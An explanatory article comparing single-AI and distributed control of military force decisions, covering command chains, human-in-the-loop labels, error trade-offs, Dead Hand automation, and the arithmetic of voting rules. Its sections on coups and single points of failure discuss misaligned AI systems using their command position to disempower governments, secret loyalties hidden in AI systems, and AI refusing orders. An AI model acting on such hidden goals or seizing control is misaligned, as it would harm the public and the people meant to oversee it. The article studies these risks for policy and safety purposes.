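# Single-system and distributed control of military AI decisions

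## What one AI system and many decision-makers mean in military command

Single-system control and distributed control are two ways to organize decisions about using military force when artificial intelligence (AI) takes part in them. In a single-system design, one AI system assesses, approves or directs the use of force across a large part of a military. In a distributed design, several people, several AI systems or both must take part before the military uses force, or have the power to stop it. The choice matters more as armed forces hand AI more of their analysis, planning and targeting. People who favor the distributed design usually argue that a single system would carry its own bias into every decision, and that having many parties involved is more stable. Both arguments use terms that people often use loosely, so those terms need to be defined first.

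### From the sensor to the strike

An order to use force moves down a chain of command, in which each person may direct the next. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control and command of the military, the United States' chain for operations runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, the four-star officers who lead joint forces. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may pass orders along but commands nobody. Congress gave the chain its present form in 1986, after operations in Iran (1980) and Lebanon (1983) in which some observers thought it was unclear whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge.

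The chain of command is shorter for nuclear weapons. Only the US president can authorize their use, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Senior officers advise the president and then transmit the order, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it.

Information travels up from sensors to the people who decide. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a "system of systems" with over 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. A single decision in such a system passes through roughly five stages, and AI can be used in any of them: sensing, assessment, recommendation, approval and execution.

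Automation reached the sensing stage in the late 1950s, when one of the first computer networks linked American air-defense centers, and current early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. At the assessment stage, software estimates what the signals mean, such as an attack, a test, or a broken sensor. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) cite reports that a security consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have already tested tools for predicting an adversary's attacks. At the recommendation stage, decision-support systems sort information and propose options, while a person formally decides. One example is a language model that Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 and promotes for planning military operations.

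The stakes change at the approval stage. Erskine and Miller distinguish decision support from automated self-defense, in which a machine's response to a cyberattack or another country's underwater drone, for instance, could start a war that no person chose to start. At the execution stage, a guided missile may steer itself to a target that a person picked. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, contrast such munitions with a Samsung sentry gun that finds targets through motion detectors but leaves firing to a person. They argue that autonomy can differ from stage to stage within one machine, so whether a weapon "is autonomous" often has no single answer.

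An AI system confined to the early stages can still have a large effect on the result. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that command-advising systems may shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. If software filters out the one radar reading that contradicts an attack warning, the person at the approval stage never sees that reading.

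### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents usually describe the human role with three phrases. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons matches them to the Pentagon's categories. A human is *in the loop* when a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further intervention. For larger decisions, such as going to war, Erskine and Miller use "in the loop" to mean that people must take an active part and nothing happens until a person starts it.

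Phrases such as "in the loop" are convenient but give little information. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgment, if any. That operator is still in the loop. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that some drones built to crash into their targets can switch between human-authorized and AI-executed modes during use, so the label can change with the mission. The phrases also don't specify how many humans or machines the loop contains.

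### Three choices behind two labels

The terms "single" and "distributed" conflate three separate choices: how many AI systems take part, how many people take part, and how many of these parties must approve before the military uses force. The third choice, the agreement rule, can require approval from any one party, a majority, or all of them.

Much of the effect that people attribute to the number of decision-makers comes from the rule for how many must agree. If three officials must all agree to a strike, any one of them can stop it. If only two of the three must agree, it takes two to stop it. If any one of them can order it, all three must hold back to prevent it. Adding a fourth official under this last rule creates another way for a strike to start, so having more decision-makers can make an arrangement more dangerous.

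A rule for approving force involves a trade-off between two errors. In a false alarm, a military uses or approves force when it should not. In a missed response, it fails to use force that a legitimate authority would rightly want. With the same people and information, a stricter rule produces fewer false alarms but more missed responses.

Nuclear planners have faced a version of this trade-off since the early Cold War. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) calls it the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must *always* be available to the president, even after a devastating attack, or the threat to retaliate won't deter anyone. They must *never* go off by accident or without authority. Feaver, a political scientist who has studied nuclear command for some three decades, argues that measures that help meet one requirement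 can make the other harder to meet. If a government lets lower-level commanders launch on their own in an emergency, an enemy can no longer disarm the country by killing its leaders, but a confused or disobedient officer can start a nuclear war. Codes that lock a weapon until the proper authority releases it make an unauthorized launch harder, but they also make it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders. Tight control can also backfire, because subordinates who fear it will stop them from doing their jobs invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about or fully understand.

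"Never" rules out only accidents and unauthorized launches. A president who gives a valid order because of a false warning violates neither half of the requirement, but the result is still a false alarm in the sense used here.

### One warning, four designs

In a hypothetical case, a country's satellites detect heat from what may be a dozen missiles leaving a rival's territory, but radar cannot yet confirm it. The government has ten minutes to decide whether to launch its own nuclear missiles before the incoming ones, if they exist, destroy its command posts. This time limit is realistic. Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines in perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate a president would have less than ten minutes, after the necessary technical steps, to take in the information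 and decide.

The table sets out four ways to arrange the decision. In the third and fourth, the agreement rule is that everyone must say yes.

| Design | AI systems | People deciding | Who can start a strike | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI approves and directs force | 1 | 0 | The AI system | Nobody, unless the designers add an override |
| One AI advises one commander | 1 | 1 | The president | The president |
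| One AI directs force, several people hold the keys | 1 | 3 | The three key-holders together, once the AI system has prepared a strike | Any key-holder |
| Several AI systems and several people must agree | 3 | 3 | All six together | Any one of the six |

If one AI system makes the whole decision, ten minutes is ample. The system estimates the probability of attack from the satellite data and sends the launch order if that probability exceeds a threshold its designers chose in peacetime. If a faulty satellite pushes the estimate over the threshold, there is no later stage where anyone could catch the mistake. An override would put a person on the loop, but that person would have to doubt the system and act on the doubt within minutes. Feaver notes that governments have had the technology for decades to remove people from the launch sequence, and that every generation of strategic leaders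 has thought the idea foolhardy.

In the advisory design, the same system sends its estimate and a few options to the president, who orders a strike or waits. This is close to present American nuclear practice, with an AI system added to the advisers. The system can't launch a strike itself, but a president with ten minutes to decide and no independent view of the sensor data may accept its estimate anyway. Automation bias is this tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Erskine and Miller think language models only imitate reasoning, and they expect the bias to get worse as users come to believe the models can reason.

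The president, the defense minister and a senior general could each hold a key to the missiles, while the AI system still chooses the targets, the weapons and the timing. Any of the three can refuse, which guards against one rash or disloyal person. Feaver mentions a similar American reform proposal, under which additional cabinet officials would have to certify some launch orders. Requiring three keys guards less well against the faulty satellite, because all three key-holders read the same system's estimate and will probably be wrong together if it is wrong. Mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they limit how much extra judges can add. The designers also have to decide whether the key-holders may strike when the AI system proposes nothing, because if they may not, the system can veto a strike too.

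The fourth design is meant to address the shared estimate by using three AI systems that were built by separate teams and draw on different sensors. To cause a launch, the satellite fault must now get past a system that reads only radar and three people who can see that the systems disagree. But in a real attack, a cut cable, an unreachable general or one hacked AI system is enough to block the reply. A government could loosen the rule, for example by requiring agreement from only two of the three AI systems and all of the people, but it would then have to accept some more false alarms.

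The labels "single" and "distributed" fit the third design equally well, because one AI system directs force across the military, but several people must take part before it does. People who debate "single" versus "distributed" control without giving the three numbers may have different designs in mind.

### Bias and noise

Here, "bias" means an error that leans the same way each time, so repeating the judgment does not remove it. "Noise" means variation between answers to the same question, which averaging can reduce.

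Suppose the evidence in the missile warning supports a 10 percent chance of a real attack. One AI system answers 30 percent every time an officer runs it, so it has a bias of 20 points and no noise. Another system answers 2, 18, 5 and 15 percent on four runs. Each of these answers is wrong, but their average is 10 percent.

The arithmetic is short. Write *b* for the bias and *s* for the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation). If the noise in each answer is independent of the rest, the expected squared error of an average of *n* answers is

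*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

If an AI system's estimates have a bias of 20 points and noise of 10, one answer has an expected squared error of 400 + 100 = 500. Averaging a hundred answers lowers that only to 401. Running one system repeatedly removes most of its noise but hardly changes its bias. Adding other systems or people can reduce the bias, but only to the extent that they err in different directions. If three systems all overestimate the chance of attack by 20 points, their average does too.

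Anyone who knows the size of a bias can subtract it. This is easy enough for a weather forecast, but there is no series of past nuclear attacks from which to measure the bias.

### What "stable" can mean

People who call a command arrangement stable may have any of three properties in mind, and a design can have one without the others.

They may mean consistency, that the same facts get the same answer. A single AI system with fixed settings can be very consistent, quite possibly more so than a group of exhausted officials. But consistency alone is a weak reason to prefer a system, since one that answers 30 percent every time, whatever the facts, is perfectly consistent.

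Nuclear strategists usually worry about crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first or escalating. This depends heavily on what the rival believes. Feaver argues that adversaries have a powerful incentive to strike early if they think a clever first strike could leave an arsenal unusable. Press (2019) describes a related danger in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, which is that the owner of a vulnerable command system may take risky steps during a crisis to protect its arsenal. One such step is to let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, which the political scientist Arceneaux argues raises the risk of unintended escalation. So the six-party design could be excellent at preventing false alarms and still tempt a rival to strike first if the rival believes that killing one general would paralyze it. Fully automatic retaliation might deter that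 rival. Erskine and Miller grant that it could in principle, but they reject it as far too dangerous.

The remaining sense is that no one person can seize the force and no single fault can make it fail. Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its error, capture or misuse is enough to make the whole arrangement fail. An AI system that approves and directs force by itself is a single point of failure, and so, strictly speaking, is a president with sole launch authority. Dividing that authority among three key-holders removes the human single point of failure, but they still share one AI system, and anyone who corrupts its estimate can mislead all three at once.

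### Where practice stands in late 2026

For now, AI mostly supports military decisions that people formally make, and there is no public record of any state giving one AI system authority over its forces. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's AI effort goes mainly into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, with nuclear uses a lower priority. Platforms such as Project Maven are already in service. Erskine and Miller find very little interest anywhere in automating the decision to use nuclear weapons, and several nuclear powers have pledged to keep that decision under human control.

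Elsewhere, the United States is pushing for more AI and more speed. In June, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of the Golden Dome missile defense (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) described the timetable in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. At a Washington hearing in September, critics complained that people may no longer be able to check targets as fast as AI produces them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

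## Arguments for one system and for many

Almost nobody argues for putting a whole military under one AI system. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, uses the word *singleton* for a future AI that could take over central decision-making for entire organizations and even societies, and treats it as a problem for security policy. Anyone who wants the case for a single-system design has to assemble it from writers who each defend a part, and several of them would reject the conclusion. The premises run roughly like this:

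1. Wars between forces with advanced AI will demand decisions faster than people can make them.
2. At that speed, a person who must approve the machine's decisions delays them without improving them.
3. Separate systems have to exchange data and settle disagreements, which costs time and leaves gaps between organizations.
4. The side that acts faster and more coherently will win, or will deter the other side from fighting.

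If all four premises hold, a government has a reason to let one system direct its forces and to keep people out of the approval stage. Critics dispute each premise. They also argue that even if all four were true, a force that perfectly obeys one system would also obey whoever captures that system.

### Speed

Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could push war beyond the speed of human thought. Victory would then depend on how well officers understand AI and state their intent, the purpose their subordinates should achieve. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, similarly thinks the dramatic change lies in command and control more than in the drones themselves, because swarms could attack from several directions and react to an enemy in real time,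 on a scale that people can't coordinate. Armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions partly because one person can direct only a few others at once, a limit that a machine may not have.

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* states the fourth premise most plainly, comparing a faster military to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. The company argues that an adversary who knows this will see less point in attacking. Scale AI sells such systems, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The comparison depends on the three quick moves being good ones. The belief that the quicker side wins owes much to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. His model of decision-making fits air combat better than fighting in a city, where many levels of command decide at once and a bad quick decision can be worse than a late one.

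In a nuclear crisis, speed can itself be dangerous. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could help trigger a war by speeding up escalation, amplifying leaders' cognitive blind spots and overloading them with information. If both sides automate, each system's reaction triggers another from the other side. So the first premise is strong when the attack itself limits the time to respond, as when a salvo of missiles is approaching a ship. It is much weaker for a decision to start a war, because a government can often wait.

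### What a person adds at machine speed

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, defend the second premise. The title refers to a scene in an old television comedy in which two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their clothes and mouths. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

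Hill and Gerras criticize the Pentagon's "humans with AI" approach. They break the argument for it into four steps: people have abilities that machines lack, machines have abilities that people lack, the two together have more abilities than either alone, and therefore they will perform better together. Hill and Gerras doubt the last step, because even if people have better judgment, they may not be able to use it inside a system that runs at machine speed.

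Hill and Gerras's reasoning rests partly on the fact that a system can propose targets faster than officers can check them. If a system proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each one, the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After eight hours 240 targets are waiting, and a new one would wait another eight hours, by which time it may have moved. Hill and Gerras expect officers in this position to improvise. Officers may approve targets in bundles without knowing what is in them, accept the machine's recommendations with little or no scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. In each case the machine makes the real decision, although a person is still formally in the loop. These workarounds also add risk, because a small deviation in one part of a complex, tightly linked system can cause a failure in another.

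They add that an AI system designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using a decision-support system. As evidence, they cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. Hiring is very different from targeting, though, and the finding could equally support changing how software presents people to the officer.

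The essay supports its main claim with known psychology, the comedy scene and the accounts of two people who used an Israeli targeting system in Gaza, but it doesn't test the claim. Still, many people who want less automation accept the same description of human approval. The Arms Control Center considers a person a rubber stamp if they must approve a thousand targets in a day. Hill and Gerras think this makes human approval a liability, while the Center counts it among the dangers of automation.

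The disagreement depends largely on who controls the pace of decisions. Officers can't slow down incoming missiles, but if the backlog comes from their own software proposing more targets than they can check, their commander could have it propose fewer.

Removing the person also has a drawback that Hill and Gerras discuss little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that autonomy is useful for processing data, making fast command decisions and operating where communications fail. But ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that current AI is most fragile in these conditions, and that no human is in a position to catch its mistakes there. The group wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), a commentary that the Army War College also published, Pfaff keeps people in the system but would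 judge it more by how well people and machines fit together and adapt under uncertainty, and less by how reliable the model is by itself.

Even if Hill and Gerras are right, their argument is about the number of people, not the number of AI systems. Three AI systems could compare their answers in a fraction of a second. So the argument supports automated approval, which could still require several machines to agree.

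### One picture and one standard

The case for a single machine depends on the third premise. Armed forces have long suffered from poor coordination between their branches, which led to the 1986 reform of the American chain of command. According to Worldcrunch, the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control program is meant to combine data from the services' ships, satellites, aircraft, tanks and drones.

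Separate systems can also disagree because they have received different information. If only half of a force's command systems receive an update identifying a convoy as civilian, half of the force holds fire while the rest attacks. Database engineers call a version of this problem "split-brain." A single system with one record avoids it as long as its communication links work.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, published by the US National Defense University, accept much of this. They are responding to the technology writer Yasmeen Ahmad, who wants databases to become "active reasoning engines." They agree that a single architecture combining current operations, past patterns and the meaning of the data could show commanders what is happening and what might happen next. But they call autonomous agents "fundamentally inappropriate" as the main drivers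 of military command. If a system does something that nobody programmed or anticipated, it may exceed the commander's intent, which they describe as "insubordination by algorithm." They also think commanders are valuable partly because they can slow things down. And a log of the data a system relied on may explain its recommendation without justifying the use of force.

Annett and Giordano's position shows that the third premise combines two claims. Sharing data closes gaps between organizations, but it doesn't require sharing the decision. Several AI systems and several people can use the same picture and still judge it separately. Any errors in the picture would affect all of them, but they wouldn't necessarily make the same errors of judgment.

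The remaining advantage is that one standard would apply everywhere. A human force contains cautious units and reckless ones, and exhausted people apply the rules differently from rested ones. A single system could use the same threshold for civilian harm in every unit at any hour, and a legislature could examine that threshold once. This is probably the most underrated argument for a single system, but a mistake in the standard would also apply everywhere. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the loss of varied judgment when everyone relies on shared models, and argues that varied judgment is how people notice what the models can't recognize.

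### An American "dead hand"

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by the American nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, is the best-known proposal to automate a decision of the highest consequence, nuclear retaliation. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons were shrinking the time between a warning and the first impact, and that the existing command system might soon be too slow for a president to learn of an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system that would detect an attack, decide and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance.

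The proposal takes its name from Perimetr, a Soviet system for automated retaliation known in the West as the Dead Hand. The strongest argument for it is that the president still makes the decision, but earlier, with weeks to think and advisers to consult. A rival who might hope to paralyze Washington with a surprise attack would know that retaliation was coming anyway.

A president can choose the response in advance but cannot judge in advance whether an attack is really under way. The proposal would leave that judgment to the AI system at the assessment stage, where a faulty sensor can cause an error. Automation can strengthen the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, which an essay in War on the Rocks calls *positive control*. But every false alarm then tests *negative control*, the "never" half, with no person to help.

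Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea in September 2019. He described himself as a strong supporter of AI across the department but named nuclear command as the one area that gave him pause. American missile submarines also weaken the argument from speed. Those at sea could probably survive a first strike, so retaliation would not have to start within minutes, provided that someone with authority and a working radio link also survived. The proposal is most persuasive if either would not survive, but a government could also respond by protecting its leaders and radio links better.

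A more recent version of the argument, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), is that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An old idea in deterrence theory helps explain why: automating a terrible threat makes it more believable, because the leader can no longer lose the nerve to carry it out. If that is right, automation may appeal to governments that want concessions from a rival as well as to those that fear a surprise attack. But the threat is believable only because nobody can call it off, which means nobody could stop a mistaken launch either.

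### A force that cannot refuse

The most developed argument for distribution concerns what happens to a military when nobody in it can refuse an order. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, describes a military as a network of nodes, each a person or machine that receives an order, breaks it into smaller orders and passes them down. Several levels down, "Take and hold this island" becomes an instruction to steer one ship to certain coordinates. Because the nodes obey, tens of thousands of people can act together.

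Military subordinates don't always obey, however. A unit may question an order that doesn't fit what it sees on the ground. Officers may delay carrying out reckless orders, and soldiers may refuse plainly unlawful ones. Torges calls this small amount of independence a safety valve. If a senior commander turns traitor or an enemy forges an order, the people below can decline to act, so the corruption doesn't automatically spread down the network.

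Automation removes, one layer at a time, the people who could hesitate to carry out an order. Torges starts with the "loyal wingman," in which one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, as in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program. The drones replace human pilots. One level up, a lead drone receives a goal, such as suppressing the air defenses in a sector, and plans the swarm's maneuvers and attacks. Other machines could coordinate the swarms, and others could coordinate those machines. In the extreme case, one person remains at the top of a network that carries out any order, including a corrupted one.

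The danger starts well before that point. Torges ties it to how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, a number that by default shrinks with each person removed from the chain. Three kinds of actor could take advantage:

- an outside enemy, who hacks a node and turns its part of the force against the rest
- an insider, such as the person at the top, who uses the force to stage a coup
- the AI systems themselves, which might make a catastrophic mistake, or might be misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and use their position to disempower the government

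Torges claims that in today's militaries no single mistake, hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe, because officers and soldiers can use their own judgment. This seems too strong for nuclear weapons, since the American president has sole authority to launch them. It is more plausible for conventional forces, but individual judgment often fails there too. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, as another essay in War on the Rocks recounts, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed several times to help the villagers and challenged the orders of Lieutenant Calley, the officer on the ground. The killing would have been worse without Thompson, but he had to step in because many of the soldiers on the ground had obeyed.

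### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, also of Forethought, discusses Torges's second threat at greater length. It starts from the fact that seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to hold the streets and officials have to keep the government running, and a plot can collapse if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need for their cooperation.

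The paper identifies three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally, for example by replacing soldiers with machines that obey only the head of state. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, and it could stay hidden until the day of the coup. Or a few people at an AI company or in a government could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The paper recommends rules that forbid AI systems from assisting coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of advanced capabilities so that no small group has sole access to them.

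The threats from insiders and from misaligned systems may also be connected. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that people who attempt such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, which today's systems can't do. Human armies are also an imperfect barrier to coups, many of which have succeeded because soldiers followed their officers. An automated force that reliably refused unlawful orders might be harder to turn against a government than a human one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's recommendations rest on a similar hope, which makes the design of those refusals very important.

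### Three safeguards, and the one that commanders resist

For decades, nuclear states have had to protect overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Torges groups their precautions into three types and proposes using them for military AI.

*Integrity of command* means the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic authentication lets a drone check that an order came from the right commander, and hardening makes the systems that carry orders difficult to break into. These measures mainly protect against outsiders and do nothing to stop a president who plans a coup, because the president's orders are genuine.

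*Containment* limits how much of the force any one node can reach and avoids weaknesses that all nodes share. Suppose one node controls an entire automated force and has a 5 percent chance of being compromised during a war. If the force is instead divided equally among ten nodes, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, an attacker who wants more than half of it needs at least six nodes. The chance of that is about three in a million, although the chance of losing at least one node rises to about 40 percent. But if all ten nodes run the same software and the attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw in it, the risk of losing the entire force returns to 5 percent.

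*Soundness of command* is a check on the orders themselves. One method is to require more than one party to agree before a large part of the force can act, as when two officers must act together to launch a missile. Another is to let lower nodes refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. This is the only one of the three safeguards that works against a legitimate commander with bad intentions.

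According to Torges, commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their control from hackers and misaligned systems. They often resist the third, the safeguard against coups, because it constrains them. It usually can't take effect without their agreement, even though they are the people best placed to stage a coup. Some of the resistance may be sincere, since a commander can fairly object that a second signature or a cautious machine will sometimes cause a missed response. But a commander who wanted unchecked power could raise the same objection, so outsiders would find it hard to judge.

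### Where the weak point goes

Defenders of a single system can reply that distribution only moves the weak point, for example to shared software. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven platform in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Even if many officers sign the orders in such an arrangement, they may all be reading the output of one model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such tools can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even where a person formally remains in control. Whoever can send a software update to every system is also a node in Torges's sense, even though that person does not appear in the chain of command.

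The agreement rule can also become a weak point. An enemy can exploit either a strict or a loose rule, and a leader who can dismiss key-holders until the remaining ones agree controls the decision alone in practice. Someone has to be able to change the rule and replace key-holders, and that power needs protection too.

A single-system design still divides authority among many people, but without a rule for how many of them must agree. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, points out that as AI gains autonomy, human influence shifts to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorization. This spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who is responsible and makes command less coherent.

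Distributing control doesn't eliminate weak points, as the objection says, but it can make them much harder to exploit if the parties differ in their software, their data and who appoints them. Three copies of one model under officials whom one leader can dismiss at will would add little protection.

### Machines that refuse orders

If machines replace the soldiers who might have refused, designers could try to build the refusal into the machines. The My Lai essay in War on the Rocks imagines a "Thompson drone" that might intervene as the helicopter pilot did. Davidson, who co-wrote the coup paper, explores how hard this would be in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (2026).

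In one scenario, a general commands a corps of autonomous vehicles and drones through an AI system. He tells the system that foreign agents have compromised the civilian government and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon. An AI system that behaves like an ordinary tool would carry out the coup, so refusal seems right.

In the next version, the general also has a written opinion that the deployment is lawful. It reached the AI system through verified channels, and it comes from the office in the Justice Department whose reading of the law other federal agencies are expected to follow. The AI system finds the reasoning unsound but doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. If it obeys, it may help to overthrow the government, but refusing means putting its own reading of the law above that of a legitimate authority. A system that does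 this could also refuse an unusual but lawful order from an honest government. A rule that AI must follow the law doesn't settle the case unless someone has decided whose reading of the law counts.

Legality may be too narrow a test of an order. In another scenario, thousands of officers each control a different part of a fully automated military, and an AI system receives a lawful order to combine all the parts under a single terminal. Anyone who held that terminal, including a thief, could direct the whole force. A check for unlawful orders would not block this order, even though it creates the single point of failure that Torges describes.

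Soldiers refuse orders one at a time and for different reasons, and a commander can usually find others who will obey. But if every unit runs the same model, an enemy who learns what makes it refuse could keep the entire force from responding, perhaps by forging evidence that its targets are hospitals. Whoever writes the grounds for refusal, possibly a private company, also gains a share of military power.

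These are reasons to keep machine refusals narrow. A system that stops and refers the question to someone independent of the commander carries less risk than one that acts against the commander, as Thompson did. A system that only stops can still do great harm in the middle of a battle, but it can't take over a country by declining to act.

### Whether rivals force the choice

A government convinced by these arguments may still worry that its rivals will automate first. Autonomous systems don't tire or freeze under fire. Torges expects dangerous concentration to arise without anyone choosing it, as militaries look for more capability at lower cost, and warns that matching an adversary can become "a forced move." Hill and Gerras think lethal systems that act without human intervention are probably inevitable, though they say they don't welcome this.

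The pressure may be weaker than this suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the risks of AI might make decision-makers more careful about where they use algorithms in areas such as early warning and strike. The article argues that both views may be right at different points in a technology's life. A general who doesn't trust a new system has a selfish reason to keep people in charge of it, because a weapon that fails in battle gives no advantage. That reason weakens as the system improves, so this caution could disappear just as the machines become capable enough for a coup.

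Competition also gives states a reason to build drones that react quickly and command posts that share data. It gives them far less reason to control the whole force from one terminal, because ten commanders with one-tenth of the drones each can fight about as fast and are harder to knock out. Waiting for a second approval is a serious problem during a missile attack but matters very little before a planned invasion, which takes weeks to prepare. A state could therefore automate much of its fighting to keep up with a rival and still require several people to agree before it starts a war or sends its forces into its own capital.

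## What mathematical models of group decisions predict

Whether a second or third approval is worthwhile depends on how often each party is wrong and how often several are wrong about the same case. Mathematicians and economists have studied this since the eighteenth century, usually with juries or companies in mind. Their results also apply to officers and AI systems, because the calculations use only error rates.

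### When a majority beats one judge

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his two conditions. Competence means that every member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is better than even. Independence means that learning whether one member is right gives no information about whether the others are. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

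Suppose each judge is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority in a group of three is then right 65 percent of the time, in a group of 11 about 75 percent, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. Accuracy rises with group size for the same reason that more tosses of a weighted coin make it more likely that most land on the favored side. If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, larger groups are less accurate, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

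The requirement of equal skill matters for the choice between one AI system and several. If one system is right 95 percent of the time and two others 70 percent, a majority vote of the three is right only 89 percent of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the best. The vote is more accurate than the best system only if each of the other two is right more than about 81 percent of the time. A government with one system far ahead of the rest would therefore get more correct answers from that system alone than from a simple majority vote, although the weaker systems might still help block false alarms under a stricter voting rule.

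Independence is hard to secure, because judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they have read the same reports, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room.

Later versions of the theorem allow for this. Suppose that in 90 percent of warnings the sensor data point toward the truth, and each judge reads them correctly 80 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent the data mislead, and each judge is right only 20 percent of the time. Overall, one judge is right 74 percent of the time and a majority of three 82 percent, but no group, however large, can do better than 90 percent, because a very large majority is almost certain to be wrong when the data mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes this limit as "the group cannot beat the facts." If a thousand analysts study one faulty satellite reading and agree that it shows an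 attack, their agreement is weak evidence of an attack.

### How many must say yes

Condorcet's theorem covers only majority votes, but the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared other rules. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) contrasts hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, where any one unit can approve it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees that can require any number of yes votes. Sah and Stiglitz studied investment projects, but approving a bad project corresponds to a false alarm and rejecting a good one to a missed response. Their formula gives the size of the trade-off between these two errors for any required number of yes votes.

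In a simple model, three judges assess missile warnings independently. Each says yes to 5 percent of false warnings and no to 5 percent of real ones. If all three must say yes before the military responds, it responds to a false warning only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent, of the time. But it responds to a real attack only when all three recognize it, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 percent, of the time, so it misses 14.3 percent of real attacks. If one yes is enough, the military misses only 0.0125 percent of real attacks but responds to 14.3 percent of false warnings.

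| Rule | False alarms | Missed responses |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 5% | 5% |
| All three must agree | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Any one of three may act | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

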